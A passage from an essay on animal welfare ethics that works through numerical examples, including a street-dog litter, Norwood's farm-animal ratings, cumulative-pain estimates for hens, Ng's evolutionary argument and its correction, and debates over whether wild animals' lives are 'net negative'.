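
Suppose a street dog has five pups. One lives for four years and the other four die at about ten weeks. Each year of life is worth 10 units to a pup, not counting the experience of dying, which is equally bad for all five.

| | Before counting its death | If dying costs 5 | If dying costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four that die young | 2 | −3 | −13 |
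| The one that lives four years | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Average for the litter | 9.6 | 4.6 | −5.4 |

The adult dogs a visitor sees dozing outside a tea stall have lives worth 35 or 25 units. The average pup's life is worth far less, and it falls below the neutral point if dying takes away more than 9.6 units, or nearly a year of good life. A pup that takes three days to starve would reach that threshold if each of those days were about 117 times as bad as an ordinary day is good, which we can't rule out.

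The figure of 10 units a year is also a guess. If a hungry, flea-bitten street dog gets only 3 units from a year, the average before counting deaths falls to about 2.9, and a much milder death would make it negative. This matters to people who run sterilisation programmes because, on the total view, whether preventing a litter like this is good or bad depends on which figures are nearer the truth. However, fewer pups may also mean more food for the dogs already there.

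### Rating the lives of farmed animals

Few animal scientists try to put a number on how good an animal's life is. The best-known attempt comes from two agricultural economists, Norwood and Lusk, in *Compassion, by the Pound*. Norwood rated the lives of American farm animals from −10, the worst, to 10, the best. The ratings are his own judgement of conditions on conventional farms. Knutsson (2013) reproduces them:

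| Product | Breeding animal | Animal raised for the product |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 8 | 6 |
| Milk | not rated | 4 |
| Chicken meat | −4 | 3 |
| Pork | −7 | −2 |
| Pork, without crates for sows | −5 | −2 |
| Veal | not rated | −8 |

If 0 is the neutral point, then on the total view it was good to create the beef cattle and bad to create the pigs. The table also shows why we can't judge a product by one animal. A dairy cow has to calve to give milk, and some calves become veal. Norwood rates the life of a meat chicken's mother below zero. She may have well over a hundred chicks, so she matters less to the total than her rating suggests, but a sow's rating of −7 makes pork look even worse.

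These ratings are one person's judgements. Knutsson, unsure what they meant, wrote to Norwood to ask how to understand the table. Tomasik, who read part of the book in draft, praised it in *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (2009) but thought its ratings "far too optimistic". There are billions of chickens, and lowering their rating by a few points would change the verdict from good to bad.

More recent work uses panels instead of one expert. For *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025), thirteen animal scientists scored the welfare of farm animals under different policies from 0 to 100, using twelve criteria that covered the animals' mental states and their whole lives. Researchers then asked shoppers what they would pay to raise the scores. On this scale 0 means extreme suffering and 100 the best achievable welfare, so a life that is neither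 good nor bad must score somewhere in between. The exact score doesn't matter for choosing between two kinds of barn, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether to breed animals to live in either.

### Counting hours of pain

In *Cumulative Pain*, Wladimir Alonso and Cynthia Schuck-Paim describe a measure meant to let people compare very different harms, such as castrating piglets without pain relief and confining sows in crates. Researchers list the things that hurt an animal, then estimate from published studies how common each one is and how long it lasts at each of four levels of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. If a broken breastbone gives a hen 2,000 hours of hurtful pain and 40% of hens have one, it adds 800 hours of hurtful pain for the average hen. Alonso and Schuck-Paim keep the totals for the four levels separate instead of combining them into a single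 score.

According to *Welfare Footprint Project*, a summary of the results for egg-laying hens, keeping a hen in a cage-free aviary instead of a conventional cage spares her 275 hours of disabling pain, 2,313 of hurtful pain and 4,645 of annoying pain. These add up to about 300 days, though some of the hours may overlap, since a hen can have a broken bone and be frustrated at the same time. Schuck-Paim also led a 2025 study of chickens raised for meat, which estimated that using slower-growing breeds spares each bird at least 15 to 100 hours of disabling or excruciating pain, according to ScienceBlog's *Preventing hours of pain in chickens*. A fast-growing chicken lives for about six weeks, or a thousand hours, so 100 hours is a tenth of its life.

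The estimates still depend on judgement. In a test described in Rethink Priorities' *Cumulative pain framework*, raters agreed more closely about acute harms than about chronic ones, and chronic harms account for most of caged hens' hours in pain. Rethink Priorities recommends training raters first and having several work independently.

This is strong evidence that aviaries are better for hens than cages, but it doesn't show whether a hen in an aviary has a life worth living. To judge that, we would also need to know how many hours she spends dustbathing, eating and dozing in the sun, and have some way of weighing those hours against the pain of a broken bone.

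### A proof that suffering must win

Katz writes in *The ethical implications of wild animal suffering for conservation and wildlife management* that most wild animals die before adulthood. In a 1995 paper, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng found it hard to imagine that an animal that dies before it can mate has a good life. He also offered an apparent proof of what he called the Buddhist Premise, that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature.

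The proof assumes that feelings use up the body's resources. Enjoyment rewards an animal that succeeds in breeding, and suffering punishes one that fails. Natural selection should produce the largest difference in feeling between success and failure that a given budget of resources allows. If ten animals fail for every one that succeeds, the species uses resources on suffering ten times as often as on enjoyment, so selection should make each failure hurt less than each success pleases. Ng thought that this would never fully make up for the number of failures, provided that extra resources bring diminishing returns.

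Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that this was a mistake. With *n* failures for each success, the best use of the budget is where

n × (enjoyment gained from a little more spending) = suffering gained from a little more spending

Suppose the strength of a feeling is its cost raised to some power *a* between 0 and 1, so that returns always diminish. The condition then implies that a success feels n^(a/(1−a)) times as good as a failure feels bad. For ten failures per success, counting the suffering of one failure as 1, this gives:

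| Power *a* | Enjoyment of the one that succeeds | Suffering of the ten that fail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.2 | 10 | Suffering is about 4.6 times larger |
| 1/2 | 10 | 10 | They are equal |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 10 | Enjoyment is 100 times larger |

Returns diminish in all three rows, but suffering exceeds enjoyment only in the first. The Buddhist Premise follows only if returns diminish so steeply that even the square of the feeling shows diminishing returns, and there is no direct evidence on whether they do. Groff and Ng think feelings may work like perception, where telling a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one is about as easy as telling a 100-centimetre line from a 110-centimetre one. If so, either suffering or enjoyment can still be greater, with the balance leaning more towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

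Groff (2019), in *How much do wild animals suffer*, warns that many writers have relied on the 1995 result, often through several sources that all trace back to it. The correction removes the only proof that enjoyment can't predominate, but it doesn't show that enjoyment does.

Some readers took comfort from the correction, reasoning that selection won't give much pain to animals that are almost certain to die soon. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, finds this plausible for an adult mayfly, which has a day or two to mate and little use for its legs afterwards. But a baby sea turtle that survives may live for another 50 to 80 years and will need pain to protect its limbs, and selection can't make that pain start only after the dangerous first weeks. The same applies to street pups, since the few that survive need a working sense of pain for years.

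Gloor adds that hunger can't fade just because it is common, since an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. An animal with internal parasites may also hurt for months and be unable to do anything about it. Groff himself gives arguments of this kind little weight. Gloor would rather study the lives of representative animals closely, which seems a better guide than any equation whose key term nobody has measured.

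### Two million eggs

The philosopher Oscar Horta argues more directly from numbers. A cod can lay up to two million eggs, and if the population is stable, only about two of the young survive to adulthood. Biologists call animals r-selected if they produce many young and give each one little care. Horta supposes that one egg in ten hatches, that there is a one in ten chance that the young can feel anything, and that each suffers for ten seconds before it dies. The expected suffering from each spawning is then 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

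Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, reply that most animals can have bad lives without there being more suffering than pleasure, because the survivors live so much longer. Let the two surviving cod live 16 years each, or 11,680 days between them, and let the suffering be as intense as possible, at 100, while an ordinary day for an adult cod is worth only 0.1. Then

suffering = 2.3 days × 100 ≈ 231

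pleasure = 11,680 days × 0.1 = 1,168

Pleasure is about five times larger than suffering (Browning and Veit say more than eight times), but this result depends heavily on the assumed values. If each young cod took a minute to die instead of ten seconds, suffering would rise to about 1,389 and exceed pleasure. If an adult cod's ordinary day were worth 1 instead of 0.1, pleasure would again be much larger. The number of eggs alone doesn't establish Horta's conclusion or its opposite.

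Browning and Veit also doubt that wild deaths and lives are as bad as people imagine. Predators often kill quickly, and even slow kills usually take minutes. The explorer David Livingstone described feeling dreamy when a lion seized him, and he noticed his injuries only after he escaped. Rats exposed to a cat become less sensitive to pain, and a drug that blocks the body's own opioids reverses this. Prey animals change where they feed when predators are about, but this may be caution rather than constant fear. Meeting needs also brings pleasure, as when a cold animal curls up in a warm den.

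Some of these points are stronger than others. The evidence from rats shows that terror can dull pain, which helps an animal caught by a lion but not one that starves. An animal can enjoy a den only if it finds one. Animals that die in their first days have little time for the other pleasures that Browning and Veit list, such as courtship, singing and raising young. Browning and Veit answer that such short lives can't add much suffering either, but the total depends on how many animals die this young.

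Their most interesting suggestion is that simply being alive may feel mildly good, because an animal that enjoys being alive will work to stay alive. If so, a contented dog on a doorstep is having a worthwhile experience even when nothing is happening to it. This feeling would also give animals a reason to avoid death even if they had no concept of it. But hunger and fear already keep animals alive, so the feeling need not have evolved, and a slightly restless animal might find more food.

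### Calling a life "net negative"

People in online discussions call a life below the neutral point "net negative". *Most animals have bad lives*, an August 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the phrase to nearly every wild animal. It estimates that there are about 100,000 fish and 100 million insects for each living human, and that most die within days or weeks. It argues that a person wouldn't accept ten minutes of torture for an extra week of life, so a fish that lives a week and starves has probably had a net negative life. The post concludes that we should generally want fewer wild animals.

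These animals' efforts to stay alive don't show whether their lives are good enough to create, just as they didn't for the miserable dog chained in a cold yard. The post compares an animal that doesn't know it could die to someone who stays to the end of a bad play without knowing there is an exit. The comparison with a week of human life is less reliable. A person's ordinary week may be worth more or less than a fish's, and people who imagine the fish's week tend to add dread that the fish may not feel.

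Schönberg (2026), in *Why we need to resist the idea of net negative lives*, disputes the premise about dying. At fourteen, Schönberg was hit by a car, broke three vertebrae and nearly died of a lung injury, but felt no pain before losing consciousness. Schönberg says being left by a loved one was a hundred times worse, and adds that if an invertebrate became conscious a week before hatching and was eaten in one second on hatching, dying would take up 1/604,800 of its conscious life. The accident is a single case in which people were there to help, and survivors of attacks have reported terrible pain. The invertebrate example is stronger, because the case for bad lives depends on when consciousness begins, which nobody knows.

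In the comments, Schönberg suggests judging by preferences instead, arguing that insects clearly show a preference to live. But an insect's flight from a shadow is no better evidence of that preference than the ant's flight from a flame, and even if an animal wants to live, that is no reason to create it.

If most wild lives are bad, clearing a forest could be a kindness to the animals that would have been born there, an inference some philosophers call "the logic of the logger". Browning and Veit reject it even if most wild lives are bad, because they think improving lives does more good than preventing them. Johannsen thinks many wild lives may not be worth living, but holds that a duty not to harm animals can outweigh the case for destroying their habitat. Wild Animal Initiative's *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* (2026) describes researchers as still building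 basic knowledge of what wild animals' lives are like.

### What more data could settle

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could investigate. They could track street pups with collars to learn how many of the missing ones find homes. They could time how long young fish take to die, test when a hatchling starts to respond to injury as an adult does, and check whether a hunted animal's stress falls once the predator has gone. Better estimates of how long farmed birds spend in pain would reduce the disagreement between Norwood and Tomasik.

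It is harder to determine how much a bad experience weighs against a good one. In the discussion under Schönberg's post, one commenter had treated a second of excruciating pain as equal to 24 hours of healthy life. Schönberg would accept ten minutes of such pain for the same 24 hours, a rate 600 times more lenient. If a street dog has four healthy years and then dies in an hour of excruciating pain, the commenter's rate implies that the hour cancels almost ten years of healthy life, which puts the dog's life well below the neutral point. On Schönberg's rate, the hour cancels six days. The two could therefore disagree about whether the dog's life was above the neutral point while agreeing on every fact about it.

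Browning and Veit think we should find out how the animal itself weighs its experiences. Demand tests are a start, but a dog in agony would presumably give up anything to make it stop, and a dog that has forgotten the agony would give up very little to avoid it. We could measure both preferences with more tests, but that wouldn't settle which one to use.

Adding up lives across animals raises the same problem as the clinic and its ten children. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad denies that benefits to one individual can make up for harms to another. If he is right, the 16 good years of an adult cod do nothing for the hatchlings, and it doesn't matter which total is larger. In the litter of five, if dying subtracts 5 units, the average is well above zero, but four of the five pups have lives that are worse than nothing. Given the same figures, someone who adds the lives together could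 be glad that the mother had the litter, while someone who agrees with Harnad could wish that she had been spayed.
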